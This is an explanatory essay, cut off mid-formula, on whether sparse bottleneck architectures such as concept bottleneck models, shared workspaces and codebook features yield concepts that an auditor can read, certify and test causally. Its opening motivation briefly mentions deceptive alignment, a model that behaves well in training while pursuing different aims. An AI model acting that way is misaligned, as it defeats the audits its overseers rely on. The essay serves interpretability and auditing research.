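# Whether sparse bottlenecks give AI models concept features that an audit can verify

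## What a sparse bottleneck is and what an audit would have to verify

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure adjusts. Developers choose the procedure but not what the network learns from it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Developers can inspect every weight of a finished model and still not know how it reaches an answer.

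A sparse bottleneck is a point in a network, or in a tool attached to a network, where information must pass through a restricted set of variables, only a few of which are active for any one input. Researchers hope these variables will be concepts, meaning units of meaning that a person can recognise and name, such as "has wings" or "legal language". An auditor, someone who investigates what a model has learned or is disposed to do, could then check which concepts the model reasons with, whereas a behavioural test checks only its answers. Barez and colleagues argue that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training but has different aims.

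### From input to activations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each one. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the list at every position using the lists at other positions. The updated list is the position's hidden state. The network's activations are its hidden states and the other intermediate numbers that the layers compute. Activations change with every input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

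At the top of the stack the model converts a hidden state into one score for each token that it could produce next. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a report from the company Guide Labs, write the score for a token $y$ as

$$\ell_y = h^{\top} W_y$$

where $h$ is the hidden state and $W_y$ is a list of weights belonging to that token. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. So a hidden state can hold information that the final step multiplies by zero, or that cancels out in the sum. That possibility causes most of the trouble below.

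### Why one neuron carries several meanings

A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and its activation is a single number. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call them polysemantic. Dreyer and colleagues found one near the output of ResNet50, an image classifier, that responded strongly to lipstick and to wild boars. Another responded to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks, according to the summary in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026). Neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models, as Elhage and colleagues reported in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

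Interpretability researchers therefore usually work with features instead of neurons. A feature is a variable, or a direction in the space of activations, that they treat as one unit. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, set out the standard model, in which the hidden state is a weighted sum of feature directions:

$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d$$

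Here $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present in the input and $w_i$ is its direction. The formula does not determine whether a feature is also a concept, meaning something a person would recognise.

Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks store more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement they named superposition. For example, suppose one neuron has to carry two features, "written in French" and "mentions a dog", each of which is either absent or present with some positive strength. French pushes the neuron up and the dog pushes it down, so $h = f_1 - f_2$. If only one feature is present, the sign of $h$ identifies it and the size gives its strength. A ReLU, a very common step in neural networks that keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, can then recover French from $h$ and the dog from $-h$. This fails only when both features are present, which happens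 in one text in ten thousand if each appears independently in one text in a hundred. More generally, Shi and colleagues report that as two such features become rarer, the share of variance that a ReLU decoder fails to explain shrinks towards zero, while every purely linear readout fails to explain at least half.

Superposition in large models is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues list it as one. Polysemantic neurons have other possible causes too. If a feature for French raises two neurons' activations equally, and a feature for dogs raises one and lowers the other by the same amount, the two feature directions are at right angles. The features don't interfere, yet both neurons respond to both. Shi and colleagues make this point with a rotation, so they define superposition by the overlap of feature directions. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) also reports that most of the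 neurons that fire for both senses of a word like "bank" encode the word's form, so the usual measures overstate how much the model compresses unrelated concepts.

If features do share space, their rarity limits the interference between them and also helps a decoder separate them. Because only a few features are present at once, the decoder can search for the few directions whose sum gives the observed activation. In the theoretical models that Shi and colleagues review, a single linear map that recovers every combination of nonzero features needs a layer whose width is nearly quadratic in the number of nonzero features. Sparse search can work with a width linear in that number, up to a logarithmic factor.

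This is the reasoning behind forcing information through a narrow channel. If only twenty variables may be active at once, a variable meaning "lipstick or wild boar" is a poor use of one of the twenty, because whatever reads the channel has few other active variables to settle which it was. Training should then favour variables that each carry one thing. (The limit has to fall on how many are active, and not merely on how many exist. A channel with few variables in total, all of them free to be active together, gives a network more reason to mix meanings.)

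The argument supports separate variables better than it supports nameable ones. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say that mechanistic interpretability rests on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms successful networks learn. They also observe that anyone who uses a sparse method assumes that features are rarely active and lie along linear directions. If that assumption is false for a model, the method will still return a list of variables.

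### What "sparse" means and where the bottleneck sits

"Sparse" can describe several properties. Sparse activation means that few of the available variables are active for any one input. A dictionary may have tens of thousands of entries, for example, with only twenty active for a given sentence. Sparse dependency means that each variable directly affects only a few others, as wet pavement directly affects whether people slip but not most other things. A system can have either property without the other. Twenty active variables might all affect one another, and a thousand active variables might form a chain in which each affects only the next. The cases below depend on these two properties. A third property, weight sparsity, means that most of a model's weights are zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) kept only about one weight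 in a thousand nonzero, and found that the part of the network needed for a simple task was roughly sixteen times smaller than in a comparable ordinary model.

Where the bottleneck sits decides what an auditor may take for granted. Developers can build it in before training. Guide Labs did this with Steerling-8B, a language model with a layer of concept variables between the transformer and the final scoring step. Its scores split exactly into parts,

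$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is a remainder that no concept accounts for. An auditor of such a model need not wonder whether the concept variables belong to the computation, since the output passes through them. What may be wrong is the labels, or the remainder may be doing most of the work. Guide Labs reports that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models trained on 2 to 16 times more computing power. These are a developer's figures for its own product, and they describe a model much smaller than the leading ones.

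Researchers can also attach a bottleneck to a finished model. The best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild another model's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. Its great practical advantage is that it leaves the model unchanged. But the model never learned to compute with the dictionary, so a tidy entry could reflect the autoencoder rather than the model. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, distinguish such methods from concept bottleneck models largely for this reason. An attached method has to match an existing model, whereas a concept bottleneck model replaces it.

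Finally, a model might have a bottleneck even though nobody constrained it to, which is the claim about a sparse workspace inside Anthropic's Claude models. In this case, an auditor must also establish that the bottleneck exists and that the relevant information does not flow around it.

### Reading, certification and use

An audit of any of these systems has to settle three questions. The first, reading, is whether a feature's name matches everything the feature encodes. This is a demanding test because a feature named "sports" may be active on every text about sport and still encode something else.

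Certification asks whether a proof or a bound exists, and under which assumptions. Madsen and colleagues supply a usable template. Fix a family of permitted changes to the model's variables. For each change, predict from the explanation alone how far the output score will move, then run the altered model and see how far it moves. The explanation agrees with the model if prediction and result never differ by more than a stated tolerance $\xi$:

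$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \le \xi$$

For an additive layer of the Steerling type, $\xi$ is zero by algebra. This guarantee covers the step from the concept variables to the scores, but not how the lower layers computed those variables or whether the labels fit. A measurement on test data is weaker evidence than such a bound, and may be weaker than it looks. Kumar and Ahuja tested existing measures of faithfulness (agreement between an explanation and what the model computes) for image classifiers by substituting random concepts. This should have lowered the explanations' scores, but the existing measures did not properly reflect the change.

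Use asks whether changing the feature inside the model changes the output as predicted.

A made-up case shows that a feature can be correctly named and still have no effect on a model's output. An insurer has a small model that scores letters of claim. For each letter, the model computes three numbers: $t$ for formal tone, $d$ for how much damage the letter describes, and $r$ for whether receipts are enclosed. The score is $0 \cdot t + 3d + 2r$. An auditor trains a detector on these numbers, and it identifies formal letters perfectly because $t$ is one of its inputs, so the name "formal tone" is right. But changing $t$ from 0 to 1 on any letter leaves the score the same. If the formula is the only route to the score, the auditor can even certify that tone never matters, because the coefficient of $t$ is zero.

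Suppose now that the weight on $t$ is 1.5 and that $t$ is also high whenever a solicitor wrote the letter, formal or not. Raising $t$ by 1 raises the score by 1.5, as the formula guarantees, so use and certification are both satisfied, but the name is wrong. An auditor who reports that the model rewards formality has missed that it also rewards people who can afford a solicitor. Madsen and colleagues describe the same fault in a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The extra information is usually called leakage.

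In another case, $t$ is clean, but ten more layers sit between the three numbers and the score. The auditor raises $t$ on 500 letters, and each time the score shifts about as far as expected. That is decent evidence of reading and of use, but nothing bounds how the score will respond on letter 501.

### Information that is present and information that is used

The first version of the insurer's model is the one most likely to mislead people, because the standard way to look for a feature is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the property is decodable. But the probe learns its own weights, so it succeeds whenever some combination of the activations tracks the property, whether or not any later part of the model forms that combination. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states as a proposition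 that there are systems in which a readout recovers a property $M$ from the representation, while the model's output distribution stays the same whatever value an experimenter sets $M$ to. Madsen and colleagues add that probes have recovered linguistic information with high accuracy even from randomised embeddings.

Trained networks often keep information they do not use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision model to count black shapes on a grid, which it did with perfect accuracy. They then used activation patching: run the model on two images, copy the activations at one location from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes to match. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count more than 90% of the time from the image patches containing objects, yet swapping those patches' activations left the answer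 unchanged. In the middle layers, a probe could read little about the total from the same patches, but swapping their activations flipped the model's answer. An auditor who searches only for what is easy to read will therefore list features that do not affect the answer and miss some that do. The patterns held over 20 pairs of images, in one small model with an artificial task.

*Encoded Early, Used Late* (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026) found a similar gap in Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer language model from Meta. The model played both sides of 28 conversations about planning research, with characters who ranged from high-school student to professor and never stated their credentials. A probe identified the partner's level best at layer 8, with 79% accuracy against 25% for guessing. The researchers then added the difference between two partner levels, such as student and professor, to the activations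 at a chosen layer and measured how much of it reached a probe at the last layer, on a scale where 1 is all of it. The result was 0.01 when they added it at layer 8 and 0.86 when they added it at layer 36, although by layer 40 a probe could hardly read the partner's level.

A change made at the readout layer itself scores about 1 by construction, so the high scores at late layers are weaker evidence than they seem. The near-zero score at layer 8 is more informative. A probe is only a proxy for behaviour, but a check on behaviour gave a similar result. Late changes altered about one in three of the model's five most likely next tokens, while changes at layer 8 altered almost none.

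So an auditor has to intervene, but interventions have their own problems. One family of methods deletes the information that a probe found and measures the change in the model's performance. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes that the result means little unless the deletion removes all the information about the target property and leaves unrelated properties intact. Deleting a concept can also push the network into a state that no real input would produce, and Kumar and Ahuja warn that its outputs there may have no meaningful connection to normal operation. Madsen and colleagues therefore count an intervention as valid only if training prepared the model for the altered states.

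A null result can also mislead. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that when researchers switch off some of a transformer's attention heads (the parts that move information between positions), later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. A feature that the model regularly uses could therefore appear unused in this test. They compare work on zebra finches, in which suddenly silencing one brain region stops the bird's song at once, while permanently damaging the same region causes a deficit that the bird recovers from. Sudden silencing stopped the song partly because it disturbed regions downstream.

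This is why the test of use requires a change "as predicted". Hu and colleagues want researchers to state the operation that a component is supposed to perform, and to derive beforehand where an effect should appear, which quantities should change, and which should not. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Harding, require something similar before they will say that an activation pattern represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, and the model must rely on that information. It must also be possible to make the model err in a predictable direction, by patching in activations from an input that has the property so that the model treats one that lacks it as if it had it. The insurer's detector for formal tone meets only the first requirement.

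## Neural modules that communicate through a small shared workspace

The idea of many processes sharing a small channel comes from cognitive science. According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed and Stanislas Dehaene and others developed, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, which coordinate through one common store. Any process can write to the store and all receive its contents, but only a few can write at once, which keeps the contents coherent. *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with driving. One process follows the lane markings and another steers, while others raise an alert at a loud noise or a child on the street. An alert must be able to override ordinary steering, whichever process raises it. According to the summary in *Biological Blueprints for Next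 Generation AI Systems* (2019), the theory also covers unconscious thought, and conscious thought is the part that attention has selected.

Bengio (2017), in *The Consciousness Prior*, made a related proposal for neural networks. (A prior, in this sense, is an assumption that designers build into a model before training.) A network reads observations $s_t$ and keeps a very large state $h_t$, which summarises all the information currently available to it. An attention mechanism then picks a few elements of the large state and combines them into a much smaller one, $c_t$:

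$$h_t = F(s_t, h_{t-1}), \qquad c_t = C(h_t, c_{t-1}, z_t)$$

$F$ and $C$ are learned networks, and $z_t$ is random noise, added so that attention can select different elements at different times. The small state represents a conscious thought.

Bengio assumes that a state this small can support a true or useful statement. For example, it's very hard to predict where each block in a toppling pile will land, but much easier to predict whether the pile will fall off the table, which is a single yes-or-no variable. His proposal contains both sparse activation, since attention selects few elements, and sparse dependency, since each statement involves few variables. In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), Anirudh Goyal and Bengio state the assumption about dependency more formally, claiming that the relations among high-level concepts form a sparse factor graph,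 a diagram in which each constraint connects only a few variables. They suggest that evolution may have enforced this sparsity by keeping working memory small.

Bengio also gives a reason to expect nameable variables, which the general argument for narrow channels does not. Like a sentence, the small state contains only a handful of concepts. If training requires the state to map onto sentences, its elements are more likely to match single words or phrases. However, he expects the state to be richer than any sentence, so an auditor who reads only the sentence will miss some of what the state contains.

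He left open how to train the attention. If training rewarded only accurate prediction, the attention would learn to select things trivially easy to predict. The 2017 paper is a proposal without experiments. *Neural Consciousness Flow* (2019) was an early attempt to build on it, with attention that selects a few nodes of a graph and the edges between them.

### One round of writing and broadcasting

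Goyal, Bengio and colleagues built a workspace into several kinds of network. Their modules, which they call specialists, can be the positions in a transformer or the separate units of a modular recurrent network (one that processes its input step by step). In an ordinary transformer, every position exchanges information with every other, so computation grows with the square of the number of positions. With a workspace, the modules communicate through a few memory slots, and computation grows in proportion to the number of modules.

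Let $R$ be a table with one row for each module's current state, and $M$ a table with one row for each slot. The write step is

$$M \leftarrow \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(M W_q)(R W_e)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) R W_v$$

where $W_q$, $W_e$ and $W_v$ are learned matrices and $d$ is a scaling constant. The product inside the brackets gives each slot a score for each module. The softmax turns a slot's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so the slot's new contents are a weighted average of what the modules offer. A larger weight for one module leaves less for the others, and this is all that "competition" means here.

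The network limits how many modules can write to the workspace. Just before the softmax, it keeps the $k$ modules with the highest scores and gives the others a weight of zero. Goyal and colleagues also tried a version without this limit, in which every module writes at least a little. In both versions, a learned gate then sets how much of a slot's old contents to keep.

The broadcast step has no such limit. Each module scores all the slots and adds a weighted average of them to its own state:

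$$h_k \leftarrow h_k + \sum_j s_{kj}\, m_j V_v, \qquad s_{kj} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(h_k V_q)(m_j V_e)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $h_k$ is the state of module $k$, $m_j$ is slot $j$, and the $V$ matrices are a separate learned set.

Suppose three modules share one slot, every state is a single number, all the matrices and $d$ equal 1, and there is no gate. The modules hold 2, 1 and 0, and the slot holds 1. Multiplying the slot by each module's state gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. If only two modules may write, the third drops out, and the softmax of 2 and 1 gives weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. The slot's new value is $0.73 \times 2 + 0.27 \times 1 = 1.73$. In the broadcast there is only one slot, so its weight is 1 and every module adds 1.73, including the third, which wrote nothing. The modules now hold 3.73, 2.73 and 1.73.

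This example also shows why a slot may be hard to read. If the two writers had both held 1.73, they would have left exactly the same number in the slot. A real slot can contain hundreds of numbers, which is enough to keep different contributions separate, but the architecture doesn't require them to be separate. It limits the number of slots and writers, but every number within a slot can be active at once. In one language modelling experiment, the workspace had two slots of 1,024 numbers each, so a single slot was as wide as the network's own layers. The argument that a limit on active variables favours variables with one meaning therefore doesn't apply to the contents of these slots.

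### What the workspace experiments measured

Goyal and colleagues compared networks with and without a workspace on a range of tasks, most of them visual. One toy task was to decide whether three clusters of dots form an equilateral triangle. Another, Sort-of-CLEVR, was to answer questions about six coloured shapes. Transformers with a workspace learned both tasks faster and reached higher accuracy. The researchers also trained modular networks on one Atari game and then fine-tuned them on another. Over 36 pairs of games, the median ratio of performance with the workspace to performance without it was 1.13 on the original game and 1.11 on the new one.

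The gain was much smaller on CATER, a set of videos in which objects move around a grid of 36 cells and may cover one another. The model has to predict where a target object ends up. An ordinary transformer was right 70.8% of the time, compared with 71.1% for a version with a workspace limited to five writers and 71.3% for one with no limit on writers. The margins of error were up to 0.4 points, so the limit had no visible benefit. The workspace was also hardly a bottleneck, since it had eight slots and the transformer received each video as a sequence of only ten items. But in language modelling, the version that let two of four modules write did best, although Goyal and colleagues note that the modular network they started from performs poorly on that dataset.

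An experiment on videos of bouncing balls gives better evidence that the width of the workspace matters. The researchers measured how cleanly the network separated different balls into different slots, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They interpret this separation as a division of labour among the modules. The network scored 0.28 without a workspace, 0.15 with two workspace slots, 0.49 with four, 0.92 with five, 0.89 with eight and 0.35 with ten. The error in predicting the balls' movements followed the same pattern. A workspace can therefore be too narrow or too wide, and the researchers had to try several widths to find the right one.

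They came closest to nameable concepts with a network of four modules that generated images of four handwritten digits in a row. They mapped which modules were active for each pixel. Without a workspace, the same module was active for every pixel. With a workspace, one module was active around the centres of the digits, another in the gaps between digits, and a third above and below them. These roles are easy to name, but the published maps cover only four images and show when each module was active, not what the slots contained.

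These results don't show whether any slot held a nameable concept. Goyal and colleagues measured accuracy, learning speed, transfer between tasks and division of labour, but they did not train a probe on a slot's contents or use activation patching to test a slot's effect. Both tests would be convenient to run on a built-in workspace because its location is known, unlike that of the J-space, the workspace Anthropic reports finding inside Claude.

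### Concept-Centric Transformers

Hong, Park and Pavlic, in *Concept-Centric Transformers*, a paper from the 2024 computer vision conference WACV, tried to turn the slots themselves into concepts. Their method replaces the final step of an image classifier. The classifier divides a picture into patches and computes a list of numbers for each patch, and the new final step keeps one slot per concept. The competition runs in the opposite direction from the one in Goyal's workspace: the slots compete for each patch, whereas Goyal's modules compete for each slot. After a few rounds of updating the slots, every patch assigns attention weights to them. The average weight on slot $c$ over all patches, $\gamma_c(x)$, serves as the relevance of that concept to picture $x$. The score of class $i$ is then

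$$\mathrm{score}_i(x) = \sum_c \gamma_c(x)\, \beta_{ci}$$

where $\beta_{ci}$ is the contribution of slot $c$ to class $i$.

Hong and colleagues add two penalties to the usual training objective. The explanation loss $\lVert A - H \rVert_F^2$ is the squared distance between the model's attention weights $A$ and the pattern $H$ given by experts' labels for the concepts in a picture. The sparsity loss penalises the entropy of the attention weights, which is lowest when attention falls on few slots. The model can also be trained without labels by dropping the explanation loss.

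They describe the resulting explanations as faithful by design, because each score is a weighted sum of the concepts' relevances. The sum is exact for any given picture, but the weight $\beta_{ci}$ is computed from the contents of slot $c$, which the model recomputes for each input. Two pictures can therefore have identical relevances and different scores. An auditor who knows only that a "beak" slot had a relevance of 0.6 can't tell whether the slot's contents also brought in information unrelated to beaks. The main experiments report accuracies and attention maps, but none of them alters a slot to see how the output changes.

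On CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Hong and colleagues used the classes as concepts and asked the model to predict one of 20 larger groups, such as "people", which contains baby, boy, girl, man and woman. The best version chose the right group 93.0% of the time, against 86.2% for the same underlying network with an ordinary final step. Some of this gain may come from the explanation loss, which uses the finer labels as extra training information. The right concept received the most attention in 83.4% of pictures, compared with 73.3% for an earlier model called the Concept Transformer. This is a good result on a direct test of whether the right concept can be read from the model's attention. But in at least 9.6% of pictures, the model must have chosen the right group while attending most to a wrong concept, such as "baby" for a picture of a boy.

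The results on birds are more worrying for an auditor. The CUB-200-2011 dataset contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with labels for attributes such as beak shape. The best version identified 91.2% (±0.2) of birds correctly when trained with these labels and 90.9% (±0.4) when trained without them. Hong and colleagues reasonably present this as a strength, since labels are expensive. But accuracy is almost the same whether or not anything ties the slots to named concepts, so it can't be evidence that the names are right. The model also did about as well as an ordinary network on 200 classes from ImageNet, a larger set of photographs without concept labels (83.7% against 83.3%).

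For the models without labels, the researchers described each slot by the parts of a picture it highlighted. One slot covered the beak and upper body of birds. Another covered the beak, eyes and tail, which are not obviously one concept. A slot that they associate with hens highlighted the background around the hen. These descriptions are plausible, but the researchers chose them after seeing what the slots highlighted. A stronger test would be to predict from the description alone where a slot will be active in new pictures.

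### Messages from a shared codebook

A slot that can hold any list of numbers can carry several meanings at once. *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication* (Liu, Lamb and colleagues, 2021) restricted modules to messages from a fixed vocabulary. The inspiration was human language, in which two people can use the word "cat" to communicate even if their ideas of a cat differ.

Their method cuts each message into $G$ segments and replaces every segment $s_i$ with the nearest of $L$ learned vectors, or codes:

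$$o_i = \arg\min_{j} \lVert s_i - e_j \rVert$$

Here $e_j$ is code $j$, and $o_i$ is the index of the code that replaces segment $i$. The receiving module gets the chosen codes joined end to end. All modules share one codebook, which is trained with the rest of the network. There are $L^G$ possible messages, so even 30 codes and 15 segments allow about $10^{22}$.

Liu and colleagues also prove a bound. Let $\varphi$ be any measure of how the rest of the network performs on a message, with absolute value at most $\alpha$, and suppose that we average it over $n$ independent examples. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the contribution of every possible message to this average is within

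$$\alpha \sqrt{\frac{G \ln L + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true expected value. With 30 codes, 15 segments, 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about $0.05\alpha$. The corresponding bound for continuous messages grows with their number of dimensions, which could be 100,000, and has an extra term for sensitivity to noise. The discrete bound is a certificate, with stated assumptions (a fixed codebook, for example). But it certifies that performance on a sample is close to performance in general, and it would hold equally well if every code were meaningless.

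The experiments also tested generalisation. With eight segments per message, accuracy on Sort-of-CLEVR rose from 76% to 88% for questions about relations between two objects, and from 57% to 63% for questions about three. Networks trained on scenes with five objects also did better on scenes with two or three. Liu and colleagues claim significant improvements in predicting movement in six of eight Atari games, but only five of the eight p-values in their table are below 0.05, and one of the others is 0.69. They deliberately chose tasks in which the modules' messages could plausibly be discrete, and they did not investigate what individual codes represented.

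### Codebook features and a test with known states

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, did investigate this. They placed codebooks inside transformers, after the attention heads, the feed-forward blocks, or both. A codebook compares an activation vector $a$ with every code by the angle between them, and replaces it with the sum of the $k$ closest codes:

$$a \;\to\; \sum_{i \in S} c_i$$

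where $S$ is the set of those $k$ codes. Each code is either on or off, with no intermediate strengths. Eight active codes from a codebook of 10,000 can transmit 91 bits, whereas 1,024 ordinary 16-bit numbers can transmit 16,384. Tamkin and colleagues started from trained models and fine-tuned them with the codebooks in place.

Testing whether codes correspond to real variables requires a task whose variables are known. The researchers used a finite state machine, a system that moves between a fixed set of states according to fixed rules. It had 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, each with ten equally likely next states. A small transformer read sequences such as 18, 00, 39 one digit at a time and had to predict the next digit. To do this well, it had to work out the current state from two separate digits. It may also have had to combine the state with the first digit of the next one, and there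 are 686 such combinations. Each layer's output had only 128 neurons, too few for each combination to have its own.

Some codes were active on particular states. One, for example, was active on the 0 of state 40. On average, when one of these codes was active, the model was in the matching state 97.1% of the time. The researchers compared each code with the best single neuron, setting the neuron's threshold to catch the same share of the state's occurrences, and the neurons averaged 70.5%.

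They then tested whether the model uses the codes. They replaced the active codes in the feed-forward layers with the codes for a different state, and measured how close the model's prediction came to the one it makes in that state. Over 500 random pairs of states, the predictions shifted strongly towards those for the new state. When the swapped codes were ones that combine a state with a digit, the predictions became almost identical to those for the new state. Swapping codes in a single layer had much less effect, because several layers carry the information. This is a good test by the standards set out earlier, because the machine's rules determine in advance what the new prediction should be.

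Tamkin and colleagues found the clean state codes in a model that had only one active code per codebook and produced valid transitions 64% of the time, compared with 97% for a transformer without codebooks. A version with 128 active codes reached 96%, but it was not the model they analysed. Codes also became less specific in later layers, where states followed by similar continuations often shared one code. An auditor who named such a code "state 40" after seeing it on a few examples of that state would miss the other states that share it.

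Ordinary text has no list of true states to compare the codes with. In a 410-million-parameter language model and a much smaller one, Tamkin and colleagues found codes for features including months, names beginning with B, and fighting. Codes don't always activate on the obvious word. In the smaller model, a code for fighting could be active on "the" but not on the neighbouring word "quarrel", perhaps because the network stores information at nearby positions. Codes again matched simple text patterns with higher precision than single neurons did, but the researchers wrote the patterns after choosing codes that looked interpretable, which they acknowledge could favour the codes.

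They also used codes to steer what the models wrote. Football came up in 7.5% of the larger model's texts by default. Switching on one football code in each affected codebook raised this to 47.5%, and replacing all eight active codes with football codes raised it to 95%. The researchers counted mentions with simple word lists (for video games, the list was just "game"). The codes clearly affect the topic, but steering can't rule out that they also carry other information. The steered models had codebooks only on their attention heads, so information could bypass the codes through the feed-forward blocks, which still passed on ordinary dense activations.

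The larger model also became less accurate. With eight active codes per attention head, it predicted 46.7% of next tokens correctly, compared with 50.5% for the same model fine-tuned without codebooks. That made it about as accurate as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. Developers have since built sparse concept layers into bigger models, such as Steerling-8B, which is about twenty times the size of the largest model Tamkin and colleagues tried.

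Tamkin and colleagues compared codebooks with sparse autoencoders, which other groups were applying to language models in the same year. An inactive code contributes exactly nothing, whereas the sparse autoencoders of the time could leave many entries slightly active, and those small values might carry information unnoticed. But a codebook model is a new network. When the researchers froze the original language model and trained only the codebooks, next-token accuracy fell from 46% to 31%, so the model itself had to be retrained to work with codes. An auditor using codebooks to examine a deployed model would be studying a retrained copy, a problem that sparse autoencoders avoid.

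## Concept bottleneck models trained on labelled concepts

Developers of a concept bottleneck model choose its concepts beforehand and train the network on examples that people have labelled with them. Tamkin and colleagues, by contrast, had to work out what their codes meant after training. Concept bottleneck models for recognising faces and animals existed by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea for modern networks.

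The model has two parts. A detector $g$ turns an input $x$, such as a photograph, into one number per concept, and a head $f$ computes the answer from those numbers alone:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

Developers can give an ordinary network this form by resizing one of its layers to have one neuron per concept. Training then uses two losses, which are measures of error that the training procedure tries to reduce. The concept loss $L_C$ compares each predicted concept with its label, and the task loss $L_Y$ compares the final answer with the right one. Joint training reduces a weighted sum of the two:

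$$\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the concept labels matter, and setting it to zero gives an ordinary network. Koh and colleagues also tried independent training, in which the detector learns only from the concept labels and the head is trained on the true concept labels as inputs instead of the detector's predictions. The basic design does not limit how many concepts can be active at once, so its bottleneck is not sparse.

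"Concept Bottleneck Models" reports tests on knee X-rays, with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and on the 200 bird species of CUB-200-2011, with 112 attributes. The bottleneck model misidentified 19.9% of the birds when its concept and species predictors were trained jointly and 24.0% when they were trained independently, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. On the X-rays, the bottleneck models were slightly more accurate than the ordinary one. The bird models got individual concepts wrong about 3% of the time, compared with 9% for linear probes on the ordinary network.

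The 3% figure may partly reflect how the birds were labelled. The annotations are noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels by majority vote. If most crows in the data have black wings, "black wings" counts as true for every crow, including one whose wings the photograph doesn't show. A network could therefore do well on the concepts by recognising the species first and then listing its attributes, whereas the architecture suggests that it infers the species from the concepts.

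### Correcting a concept at test time

If a radiologist notices that the model has mistaken an artefact in an X-ray for a bone spur, she can overwrite the predicted value for that concept, and the head recomputes the arthritis grade without retraining. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with the true labels. Replacing two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

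Correcting the predicted concepts for a bird is less direct, because in most of the bird models the head takes logits as input. These are unbounded scores that a sigmoid function converts into probabilities between 0 and 1, and a probability of exactly 1 would need an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues therefore set each corrected logit to the 95th or 5th percentile of its values in the training data, and they corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours. Accuracy again improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups of attributes.

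These corrections also test whether the head uses a concept in the way its name suggests. One X-ray model with a $\lambda$ of only 0.01 failed this test, because replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased its error. Independent training gave the most accurate grades once all ten concepts were correct, but slightly less accurate ones before any correction. Koh and colleagues concluded that task accuracy and concept accuracy are not enough to predict how well corrections will work.

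### How a correct concept can carry extra information

Replacing a predicted concept value with the true one can make a model less accurate. Suppose a model is given equal numbers of sparrows and gulls, and outputs 0.6 for "has wings" on every sparrow and 0.9 on every gull. The head predicts "gull" if the value is above 0.75 and "sparrow" otherwise, so it always gets the species right. The concept is also always right, since both birds have wings and both values are above 0.5. But if an auditor rounds the values to 1, the head predicts "gull" for every bird, and species accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Likewise, if a person corrects a single sparrow's 0.6 to the true value of 1, the head misclassifies that sparrow as a gull.

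Leakage occurs when the number for one concept also encodes other information, as when the number named "has wings" also encodes the species. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatments from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. Training can then make the number for tumour grade encode signs of spread as well, so a doctor who corrects the grade would unknowingly change that information too.

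Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with two quantities from information theory. The entropy $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about $y$, and the mutual information $I(a, y)$ is the part of it that knowing $a$ removes. If $y$ is the right answer, then $s(a) = I(a, y)/H(y)$ is the share of the uncertainty about the answer that $a$ removes. The concepts-task leakage of concept $i$ is the amount by which this share is larger for the predicted concept than for the true label, or zero if it isn't larger:

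$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\{0,\; s(\hat{c}_i) - s(c_i)\}$$

In the bird example, the wing score removes all the uncertainty about the species, while the true label removes none because every bird has wings. The leakage is therefore $1 - 0 = 1$, the highest possible value. Rounding the wing score reduces the leakage to 0.

Interconcept leakage is the extra information that two predicted concepts have about each other. Parisini and colleagues divide the information that two variables share by the geometric mean of their entropies, which gives $r(a, b) = I(a, b)/\sqrt{H(a)H(b)}$, and again subtract the value for the true labels:

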